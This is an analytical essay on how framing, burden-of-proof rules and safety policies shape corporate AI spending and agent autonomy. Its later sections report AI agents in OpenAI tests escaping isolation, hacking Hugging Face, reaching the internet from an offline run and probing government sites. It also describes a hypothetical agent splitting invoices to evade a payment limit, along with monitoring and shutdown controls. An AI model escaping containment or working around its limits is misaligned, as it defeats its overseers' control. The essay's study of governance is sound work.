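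Pichai's point about spare capacity lowers those thresholds. If a company could recover half of the $200bn, each would halve. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg gave some evidence that companies could recover their spending. He said others were offering to pay much more for Meta's computing capacity than it had cost. But those offers came while capacity was scarce. If demand for AI fell short for everyone, many companies would have spare capacity to sell at the same time. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) describes a related warning from the International Monetary Fund that the revenue companies have promised each other would disappear just as the investments it supports failed.

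### What they spent

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2025 | About $91bn | $72.2bn |
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2025 | $24.0bn | $19.4bn |
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $51.4bn | $34.9bn |
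| Planned capital spending, 2026 | $195bn–$205bn | $135bn–$145bn |
| Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | −$9.1bn | −$2.1bn |

Alphabet and Meta both plan to spend about twice as much in 2026 as they did in 2025. The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), with the 2025 total worked out from quarterly growth rates. Most of the Meta figures come from *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

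Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative in the second quarter, for the first time in at least a decade, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). In the third quarter the company issued $28.7bn of debt and $12.4bn of new shares, and bought back no shares. The negative figure somewhat exaggerates the effect of building data centres, because changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and tax used $17.4bn of cash in the quarter. Without those changes, free cash flow would have been about $8.4bn.

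Meta has cut back elsewhere to help pay for AI. Gerut reports that it is moving money out of Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business. It also cut about 8,000 jobs in May. A researcher who looked only at Reality Labs would conclude that Meta is cautious.

Dina reports that Alphabet also had $811bn of contracted future spending at the end of June, about $500bn more than a quarter earlier. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts the commitments in Alphabet's October filing at $1.08tn, some running past 2031. Once a company has signed such contracts, writing a more cautious memo can do little to reduce its spending for years.

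### Did the language matter?

In October 2026 Zuckerberg described how Meta had decided to invest in AI infrastructure. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta committed $100bn or $200bn before anyone there could tell him it would work. When Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, whether he was sure, Wang said it wasn't clear at all. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, kept warning that failure would be enormously expensive, and Zuckerberg admitted she had scared him a little.

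Li's warning about the danger of acting is one clear case of a risk-first warning failing to stop an investment, although Meta might have spent even more without it. The story comes from the person who took the gamble, and a story about overcoming doubt flatters him if the gamble succeeds.

By 2026 both chief executives were talking more about opportunity in their prepared remarks. "The opportunity in front of us is massive," Zuckerberg told investors in July. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said that AI investments were "redefining what's possible" across Alphabet's business. Spending rose quickly whether the executives stressed risk or opportunity, so their wording seems to be a poor predictor of what these companies would do. The comparison is rough, though, because Pichai made his remark about underinvesting in answer to a question about overbuilding, a subject that executives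 don't have to raise in prepared remarks.

Competition and demand explain the increase better. Gerut cites Melissa Otto of the data company S&P Global, who expects capital spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404bn in 2025 to $790bn in 2026 and $1.2tn in 2027. Companies whose leaders talk differently are all spending more. Li gave another reason in April, saying "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs" (quoted in CEOInterviews' *Susan Li on compute infrastructure*). That doesn't contradict her private warning, because a company can need more capacity than it forecast and still lose a great deal of money if the products fail.

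Executives also have to persuade shareholders. Meta's shares fell by more than 6% after hours when it raised its spending plans in April, Fortune (2026) reports, while shares in Alphabet and Amazon rose, partly because both reported AI-related growth in their cloud businesses. When asked about the return on Meta's investment, Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question". A statement that underinvesting is the greater risk may therefore be a defence of a spending decision already made.

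### Annual filings and earnings calls

Large American companies give two very different accounts of AI, one in their securities filings and one on earnings calls. US rules require them to describe the main risks to investors in an annual report, the Form 10-K, and to report important changes in a quarterly Form 10-Q. On earnings calls, executives present the quarter's results and answer analysts' questions.

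The law influences what companies write in their filings more than their outlook does. A company that omits a serious danger may be sued if the danger materialises, while an unnecessary warning does it little harm. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 adds another incentive to warn, because it protects companies from some lawsuits over incorrect forecasts if they include meaningful warnings with them. On a call, an executive can meet that condition by directing listeners to written warnings.

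Meta's July call follows this pattern. Chad Heaton, a finance executive, began by saying that actual results might differ materially from the company's expectations, and referred listeners to the earnings release and the 10-Q. Zuckerberg then described Meta's plans. In his prepared remarks, he used "opportunity" or "opportunities" four times and never used "risk". Both men spoke for Meta on the same afternoon, so the contrast reflects their different tasks rather than a change in the company's view.

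Every large company has a reason to warn investors about AI, so a warning is weak evidence of how worried its managers are. Suppose that 95% of companies with serious doubts about AI include a warning, and so do 90% of companies without such doubts. If the two groups are equally common, finding a warning raises the probability that a company has serious doubts from 50% to only 51%. A new and specific warning, such as a description of how an agent made unauthorised payments, would be stronger evidence.

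Counting words is also unreliable. Pichai's 2024 answer contains the word "risk" twice, so a program that treated every mention as a sign of caution would misclassify it as an argument for restraint. Researchers who compare filings with calls therefore need to record whether each passage describes the danger of acting or of falling behind.

Filings can also show boldness that executives don't express on a call. Alphabet's $1.08tn of commitments is a better measure of its willingness to invest than Pichai's words. Dina notes that Meta has disclosed no comparable total, so investors can't check Zuckerberg's figure of $100bn or $200bn against a filing.

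What executives tell employees can also differ from what they tell investors. Dina reports that Zuckerberg told staff in July that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as expected. On that month's investor call, he said that AI investments in advertising were paying off. Both statements could be true, since one concerned agents and the other advertising, but he told each audience the part that mattered to it. In August he made a third case, this time to the public, in an essay that defended the infrastructure spending as a way to distribute superintelligence widely, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026).

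### How firms limit their agents

Alphabet and Meta are deciding how much to invest, but for firms that use agents, autonomy is often the harder decision. Gibson (2026), in *AI agents are testing corporate governance*, reports on an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. When AI deployment outpaces their rules and controls, 56% said they press ahead within agreed risk limits, and a third said they delay deployment until the controls are ready.

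Most of these executives report some restraint, but not the kind that stops a project. How much the limits restrain an agent depends on whether they prevent anything it would otherwise do. A rule that the agent can't pay more than $5m at a time has no effect if the payments firm's largest invoice is for $200,000.

IBM chose the survey's questions. It sells AI systems and software for governing them, so it benefits if executives worry that their controls are inadequate. The findings support that worry, since only 37% said their governance was designed to grow with their use of agents, although three-quarters expected agents to have some autonomy over decisions by 2027. The answers may still be accurate despite IBM's commercial interest.

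Infosys, another vendor, co-produced the survey reported by Business Standard, in which most firms said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based work. A firm may give an agent simple work because it fears mistakes or because that is where the agent saves the most money, so the share alone doesn't measure restraint. One technology executive quoted in the article argues that most companies should use cheaper, less capable models for now, partly for reasons other than security.

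The survey attributes the limits to firms' lack of governance, access to data and clear accountability. Only 16% of firms said their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents. A firm with poor security has a reason to restrict even an agent that always does what it is told, because a criminal could take control of it. Business Standard instead attributes the limits to fear of rogue agents, and its article opens with an OpenAI agent that escaped its controlled environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But the article also says that businesses worry less about an agent developing its own agenda than about an unpredictable system with access to important operations making unintended decisions.

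Some of the restrictions change what an agent does more than how much human approval it needs. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI recommends using several specialised agents instead of one with access to everything. In the payments firm, one agent could match invoices to orders and another could send the money. Neither could both invent an invoice and pay it, so the firm might safely allow each more freedom within its own task.

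#### After an incident

IBM's survey suggests that fear of failure does not reliably lead firms to tighten their AI rules. Eight in ten executives said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but only 40% of the affected organisations cited a change in AI governance policy in response.

The second group may not have ignored the problem. IBM's definition of an incident covers agent failures, exposed data, bad decisions and security breaches, and many of these need a repair more than a new policy. A finance department could also lower an agent's payment limit the same afternoon without changing the governance framework. Still, the result shows that a frightening event does not guarantee a formal change.

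Unclear responsibility may be one reason. Nearly all the executives (98%) said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked who was accountable for harm caused by agents, only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. They also disagreed about who should be legally liable when an AI system causes serious harm. 20% wanted the user and the vendor to share liability, 14% wanted the vendor to be liable, and 19% wanted rules that don't yet adequately exist.

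### Records of what people allow

Agents' settings and logs are better evidence of autonomy than surveys, which rely on executives to know what their agents are allowed to do. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code let users approve actions one at a time or allow some kinds of action in advance. Researchers can use records of those choices to measure autonomy directly and to track the same person for months.

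The average in such records can rise even if nobody grows more trusting with experience. Suppose 50 cautious users let an agent act without approval in 10% of sessions, and 50 bold users do so in 50%. The average is 30%. If half the cautious users then stop using the agent, the average among those who remain rises to about 37%, although none of them has changed their behaviour. To tell whether people have grown more trusting, researchers have to compare each person's later choices with their own earlier ones.

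Fewer approvals also don't always mean less supervision. An experienced user may stop approving every step but still watch the work and interrupt when something looks wrong. In the payments firm, a clerk who reviews a daily list and can recall a payment may catch more errors than one who clicks "approve" 400 times. Logs of interruptions, reversed actions and missed errors would help distinguish supervision from neglect.

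### Separating framing from other causes

A firm can change its decision about an agent for good reasons unrelated to how the decision is framed. The table shows how four such reasons, taken one at a time, would affect the payments firm. The figures are again hypothetical expected values.

| What changes | Keep sign-off | Remove sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **$1.00m** | **$1.15m** |
| An incident elsewhere leads the firm to raise its estimate of the chance of the large loss from 10% to 15% | $1.00m | $0.98m |
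| The vendor agrees to bear three-quarters of the large loss | $1.00m | $1.30m |
| A good record under sign-off lowers the estimated chance to 5% | $1.00m | $1.33m |
| Cheaper competitors will take $0.3m of profit if the firm keeps sign-off | $0.70m | $1.15m |

In the second row, a board that ranks options by expected value would switch to keeping sign-off after reading about another company's accident. It would do so because it had revised its estimate of the probability of an accident, though an outsider might call the change fear. The third row matters to many firms, since 33% of the executives in IBM's survey expected to need formal rules or contracts on vendors' liability before agents could make decisions without approval at each step. Such a contract could persuade a board even if a change of wording would not.

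Regulation also differs by place. In the European Union, 41% of IBM's respondents said they were speeding up investment in governance before the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply in December 2027. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 61% named national AI strategies as the main driver. If a study found that European companies talked more about risk and set tighter limits on their agents, regulation could explain both.

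Public statements and one-off surveys can't separate the effect of framing from the effects of incidents, laws and competitors, which change what managers say as well as what they do. A company with many subsidiaries could better isolate the effect of framing with an experiment. Suppose it has 40 subsidiaries, each with the same payments agent. It requires 20, chosen at random, to use a risk-first template for proposals about the agent, and the other 20 to use an opportunity-first template with the same figures and options. After a year, the company compares the largest payment that each subsidiary lets its agent make alone.

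| | Average limit at the start | Average limit after a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-first template | $5,000 | $6,000 | +$1,000 |
| Opportunity-first template | $5,000 | $8,000 | +$3,000 |

The best estimate is that the risk-first template lowers the limit by $2,000 compared with the opportunity-first template. The agent's improving record had probably raised limits in both groups, so someone who looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that risk-first proposals increase autonomy. An accident at another company or a new law would also affect both groups, so neither would explain the difference between them. Assigning the templates by lot matters because cautious managers would otherwise tend to choose the risk-first one.

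With only 20 subsidiaries in each group, one finance director who set an unusually high limit could distort the averages, so the company would need to check how widely the limits varied before trusting the result. It should record spending on the agent separately, since a template might lower the payment limit while raising the budget for testing. It would also need to compare the fraud and errors in each group with the hours clerks spent on approvals to judge whether the lower limit was worthwhile.

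## Risk rules and the burden of proof

A company that requires its subsidiaries to begin every proposal with the risks has turned a framing into a rule. Other rules go beyond the order of a document and set how much risk the organisation will accept, who must produce evidence, and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Risk appetite

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk appetite as the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. The board of the payments firm might accept at most a 5% chance in any year of losing more than $1m to wrong or fraudulent payments. The chance of the $2.0m loss is 10%, so under this rule the firm would keep sign-off, even though removing sign-off is worth $0.15m a year more on average. The decision would be the same whether the finance director's memo opened with savings or with fraud.

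A risk appetite written as a ceiling guards only against taking too much risk. A finance department that automates nothing stays under the ceiling every year, and nobody asks what that cost. The board could balance the rule by requiring the department to report any option it turned down that was worth more than, say, $0.1m a year on average.

Many organisations base their AI rules on one of three documents, two from ISO and one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All three define risk more broadly than most managers do.

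| Document | What "risk" means | Where opportunity comes in |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018), general guidelines on managing risk | The effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good, bad or both | As part of risk itself |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide | The likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | Users record a system's expected benefits, but most of the guidance concerns harm |
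| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requirements for managing AI that auditors can certify | The effect of uncertainty | Organisations must plan for "risks and opportunities", but only risks have detailed procedures |

ISO's definition of risk covers an unexpectedly large saving as well as a fraud, so both of the director's memos are about risk. But a firm that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and assess how the system could affect people and society. It doesn't have to make a comparable assessment of benefits it might miss. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws on AI.

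None of the three documents fixes how much risk a firm should accept. NIST leaves that to each organisation, but gives two instructions that can conflict. It says development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when severe harm is occurring. Elsewhere it says organisations should demonstrate that a system is safe before deploying it. If nobody has shown an agent to be either safe or dangerous, a firm could proceed under the first instruction but would have to wait under the second.

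### Two rules that differ in one case

The rule "stop if shown unsafe" lets a project go ahead unless someone produces good evidence of danger, while the rule "proceed only once shown safe" holds it back until someone produces good evidence of safety.

| What the evidence shows | Stop if shown unsafe | Proceed only once shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | Proceed | Proceed |
| The system is unsafe | Stop | Stop |
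| Neither | **Proceed** | **Wait** |

The rules disagree only in the bottom row, but most hard cases are there, because the board would have little to argue about if the evidence were clear.

The payments agent shows how difficult it can be to leave that row. Removing sign-off pays on average as long as the yearly chance of the $2.0m loss is below one in seven. Suppose the board has only the agent's record to go on, and wants 95% confidence that the chance is below that level. An agent whose yearly chance of the loss is exactly one in seven gets through n years without it with this probability:

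> (6/7)^n

The figure falls to 5% when n is about 19, so the agent would need roughly 19 clean years to pass.

An agent at the break-even level has about a 7% chance of causing the large loss in any six-month period, so critics could not use a $2.0m loss during a six-month trial to show, by the same 95% standard, that removing sign-off is a bad bet. The board would learn more from finding out how the loss happened.

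The standard of proof can matter as much as the choice of rule. If the board asked for 50% confidence instead of 95%, four and a half clean years would be enough. If it accepted the vendor's assurance, the agent could start immediately, even though the rule still officially required proof of safety.

The rules also change who looks for evidence. When a project must wait for proof of safety, its supporters have a reason to test it. They lose that reason if the project can go ahead unless someone proves danger, because a test can then only hurt them. Critics may want a test but have neither the money nor the access to the system to run one.

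### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate, and its report of June 1986 describes the decision to launch in detail.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, told NASA in a conference call that cold would stiffen the rings. Thiokol recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest joint on any earlier flight. The forecast for the morning was far below that. NASA's managers challenged the data, pointing out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately.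 One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they came back, the company approved the launch.

In a normal flight review, contractors had to show that their equipment was ready. The engineers testified that this call had reversed the burden of proof. Roger Boisjoly told the commission that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund said they "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

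That evening's evidence belonged in the bottom row of the table. The engineers had a plausible mechanism and a worrying flight at 53°F, but a seal had also been damaged on a warm day, and there had been no flights near the forecast temperature. Under NASA's usual rule, that would have been a reason to wait. The managers reversed the rule through the questions they asked, without rewriting it, and the engineers went along.

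Some of the uncertainty was avoidable. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings. When the commission looked at all the flights, it found damage on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above, but on all four below that. With this comparison, the engineers might have met even the unfair standard.

A single disaster can't show that "proceed only once shown safe" is the better rule in general, because no commission investigates the launches that caution delayed needlessly. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers did not knowingly gamble but followed NASA's customs for settling engineering disputes. In her account, years of safe returns with damaged rings had shifted the organisation's reference point long before the call, so that it regarded the damage as acceptable.

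### What AI developers have promised

Several AI developers publish policies on when they will hold a model back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists what these policies share. One common element is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the developer has protections against it.

Such policies change the burden of proof at a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (current version April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. A model below the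 thresholds faces fewer demands, so the company's obligations depend heavily on the tests that place a model above or below them.

#### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft.

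OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review of both its behaviour and its safeguards before moving to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. These details come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

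The evidence has to show different things at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies on isolating and monitoring a model because it does not yet trust the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm. Isolation is no longer enough when employees use the model for real work, because it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before that stage, the model must therefore pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, including replays of past coding work. Before public release, OpenAI adds more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models.

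These stages resemble the conditional opportunity-first memo. Each review specifies the tests for a model and what passing them allows, and experience at one stage is used as evidence in the next. For instance, OpenAI uses what it learns from its own employees' work when it decides on a public release. However, most of the tests leave room for judgement about what counts as a pass, unlike the payments memo's "errors below an agreed limit".

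#### Anthropic's policy and its competitors

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, contained a plain version of "proceed only once shown safe". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

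Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that every developer of a sufficiently dangerous model make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

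An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. It counts a model as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
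| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The commitments involve two burdens of proof. Anthropic has to show that its model is safe once the situation in the top row applies. But that situation applies only if there is clear evidence about competitors, which is hard to get because companies keep their research secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information and have to use its judgement. If it can't tell whether a rival is six months or two years behind, the commitment to delay may never take effect. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations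 too, but does not commit to doing so.

The policy also changes the reference point by allowing Anthropic to measure a model's risk against a world in which rivals have already released similar models, rather than one without such models. Measured this way, the same model adds much less risk. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the board, must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

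OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of its framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, and its September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it did not attach a list of situations as Anthropic did.

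If a company's promise weakens when a rival is careless, its strength depends on how rivals behave. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade and failed xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. These three may not have models strong enough to trigger the clauses, but the spread of grades makes it hard to assume that all developers would hold back together. OpenAI now wants common rules, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan under which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds. OpenAI has left open where the first threshold would lie and how a developer would pass it.

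#### Microsoft's rule for single actions

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, applies to what a model does during a task. According to THE Journal's report, Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the job. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training, and it expects a revised version to guide how it develops models from 2027.

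Such a rule would determine what the payments agent does when a regular supplier's invoice exceeds the agent's limit. An agent that prioritised finishing the task might split the invoice into two smaller payments. Under Microsoft's rule, it would leave the invoice unpaid and tell a clerk. The supplier might be angry, and the firm would know about that at once, whereas it might never notice the split payments. A company that adopts the rule therefore has to accept visible failures and avoid judging its agents only by how many tasks they complete.

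### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. These stoppages offer a rare view of how a developer's rules work under pressure.

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into parts of the company's own research systems. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, and that they were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could measure their full ability.

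OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, of 18 August, describes this incident and, as a separate concern, early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and began to rewrite its safety framework.

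OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards but did not ban the model.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training exercise that should have run offline reached the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed,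 correctly in this instance, that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

OpenAI then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had itself attacked the system again. It also gave up training the model involved, even though the training signal had correctly penalised what the model did. The company added blocks in two independent layers before work resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted in offline environments.

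Accounts differ on how long the full halt lasted. 日本時事新聞 reports that it began on 20 September, which would mean it lasted 11 days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. By that account, most of the work stopped for about six days.

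Both pauses began under the rule "stop if shown unsafe", since the work ran until something went wrong. The second then switched to the other rule when OpenAI promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This change matters because people who want to restart after an accident usually have a repair to point to, and a repair is easy to mistake for evidence of safety.

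The written safety case seems to have helped. Because it stated its assumption, OpenAI could see that a question to a chatbot had shown an argument it relied on to be false, whether or not the agent had done any harm. Without that stated assumption, the company could have treated the question as a minor lapse rather than a reason to stop its most valuable work.

The pauses are weaker evidence that the rules kept the models contained. OpenAI had tightened network access in August, and an agent still got online a month later. The company also decided for itself when it was ready to restart. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published investigations of the July incident, but investigating an incident does not confer the power to refuse a restart. The pauses also do not show a framing effect, because the company had learned alarming new facts each time.

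### Do gates speed things up?

A gate is a point where a project must pass a review to continue. Supporters argue that gates can speed up deployment by building trust, although they would seem to slow projects down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists building trust as one of its aims.

In the payments firm, the head of audit might veto a proposal to remove sign-off altogether but accept one that starts with payments under $500 and raises the limit tenfold after each clean quarter. The agent would reach $50,000 after two quarters, while the proposal to remove sign-off would still be in committee. Later reviewers also would not have to repeat the checks made at earlier stages. Anthropic makes the related claim that its earlier policy was a successful "forcing function", meaning that public deadlines and conditions made the company do safety work that commercial priorities would otherwise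 have displaced.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on what would have happened without the gate. The gate saved time if the head of audit would have vetoed the full proposal, but delayed it by two quarters if the board would have approved it in a week. No study seems to compare similar organisations with and without such gates and measure which gave their AI systems more autonomy after a few years.

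Critics reply that gates become formalities. For example, in 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its contractors had recently completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. The people preparing it had the burden of proof, as "proceed only once shown safe" requires, but they treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

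AI developers face the same danger, since the company that writes the safety case also wants to release the model. Anthropic arranges an outside review of its policy about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. Frequent gates can also weaken the evidence. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, and found that this schedule led teams to prioritise frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods. It lengthened the interval in 2024.

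A safety review is less likely to become a formality if someone outside the project attacks the safety case, perhaps by holding a premortem on it. OpenAI does something similar when it has several of its strongest models try to break out of its own isolated environments. A review that has never rejected anything is also suspect. The payments firm could occasionally submit a faulty agent to see whether the reviewers reject it.

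The other complaint is that gates block useful work. Requiring 19 clean years from an agent is an extreme case, but milder tests can also block useful work if they are set before anyone understands the technology. Anthropic stopped prescribing detailed lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". Delay can also reduce safety. OpenAI argues that AI gives defenders of computer systems a temporary advantage over attackers, so withholding a capable model would leave flaws unrepaired. OpenAI sells such models and gains from the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

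An organisation can reduce the conflict by opening a gate for some users before others. OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity abilities to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak, while the public gets a more restricted service. The payments firm could likewise begin with suppliers it has paid for years. The "wait" in the bottom row of the table can apply to just the dangerous part of a project, while the firm goes ahead with the rest.

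### What a rule can do that wording cannot

A memo can make an unsure board more or less worried, but only a burden of proof determines what the board does if it stays unsure. That decision is the same whether the director is an enthusiast or a pessimist.

The board can also choose the rule before it knows which project will come up. A director who wants this year's bonus has a reason to call weak evidence sufficient, but has less to gain from leniency when the board decides in advance how much evidence to demand of any agent.

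Some rules can be built into technical systems so that they apply even when nobody is there to follow a written instruction. OpenAI's researchers now run their work through a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. For frontier research, output also stops if the Control Room itself breaks down. The engineers have built in the rule "proceed only once shown safe", so the models stop when nobody can tell whether the controls work.

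Framing still affects decisions made under a rule, because someone has to interpret terms such as "strong argument", "sufficiently minimised" and "significant lead", and that person will be reading a memo that frames the decision. The Challenger engineers worked under a rule that favoured caution, but lost its protection during one conference call. An organisation can also change a rule when the disadvantages of keeping it seem too great, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

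The payments firm can leave less to interpretation by choosing a test with a measurable result. Suppose its auditors plant 200 forged invoices over six months and the agent rejects every one. The board can then be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than about 1.5% of forgeries like those (roughly 3 ÷ 200). The rule should specify beforehand how many misses the board will tolerate, who counts them, and when the board will decide. It should also specify what happens if the board has not decided by then, because otherwise sign-off will stay in place by default, even if the agent has passed the test.

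## Formal arguments for and against caution

A rule that requires human sign-off until an AI agent passes a test protects the firm but costs money. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on what the firm learns by waiting and whether it could undo a mistake, and how a memo frames the decision doesn't affect either one.

### Two years of payments

Suppose the 10% in the payments example is the chance that the agent has a hidden flaw, rather than a risk of loss that recurs every year. Without sign-off, a sound agent saves $1.5m a year and a flawed one loses $2.0m in its first year. With sign-off, the firm saves $1.0m a year either way. The board looks two years ahead and values next year's money as highly as this year's.

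If the board removes sign-off now and can bring it back after a bad first year, the two years are worth:

> Sound agent: 1.5 + 1.5 = $3.0m
>
> Flawed agent: −2.0 + 1.0 = −$1.0m
>
> Average: 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = $2.6m

The firm may not be able to go back. It might have dismissed the clerks, or criminals might hold supplier records that it can't replace. If the $2.0m loss then recurs in the second year, a flawed agent costs $4.0m:

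> 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × (−4.0) = $2.3m

The board could instead keep sign-off for a year while a test reveals whether the agent is sound, and remove it only if it is:

> First year: $1.0m
>
> Second year: 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = $1.45m
>
> Total: $2.45m

The firm should deploy now if it can reverse a failure and wait if it can't. Keeping sign-off for both years regardless of the test result is worth $2.0m, the least of the four options.

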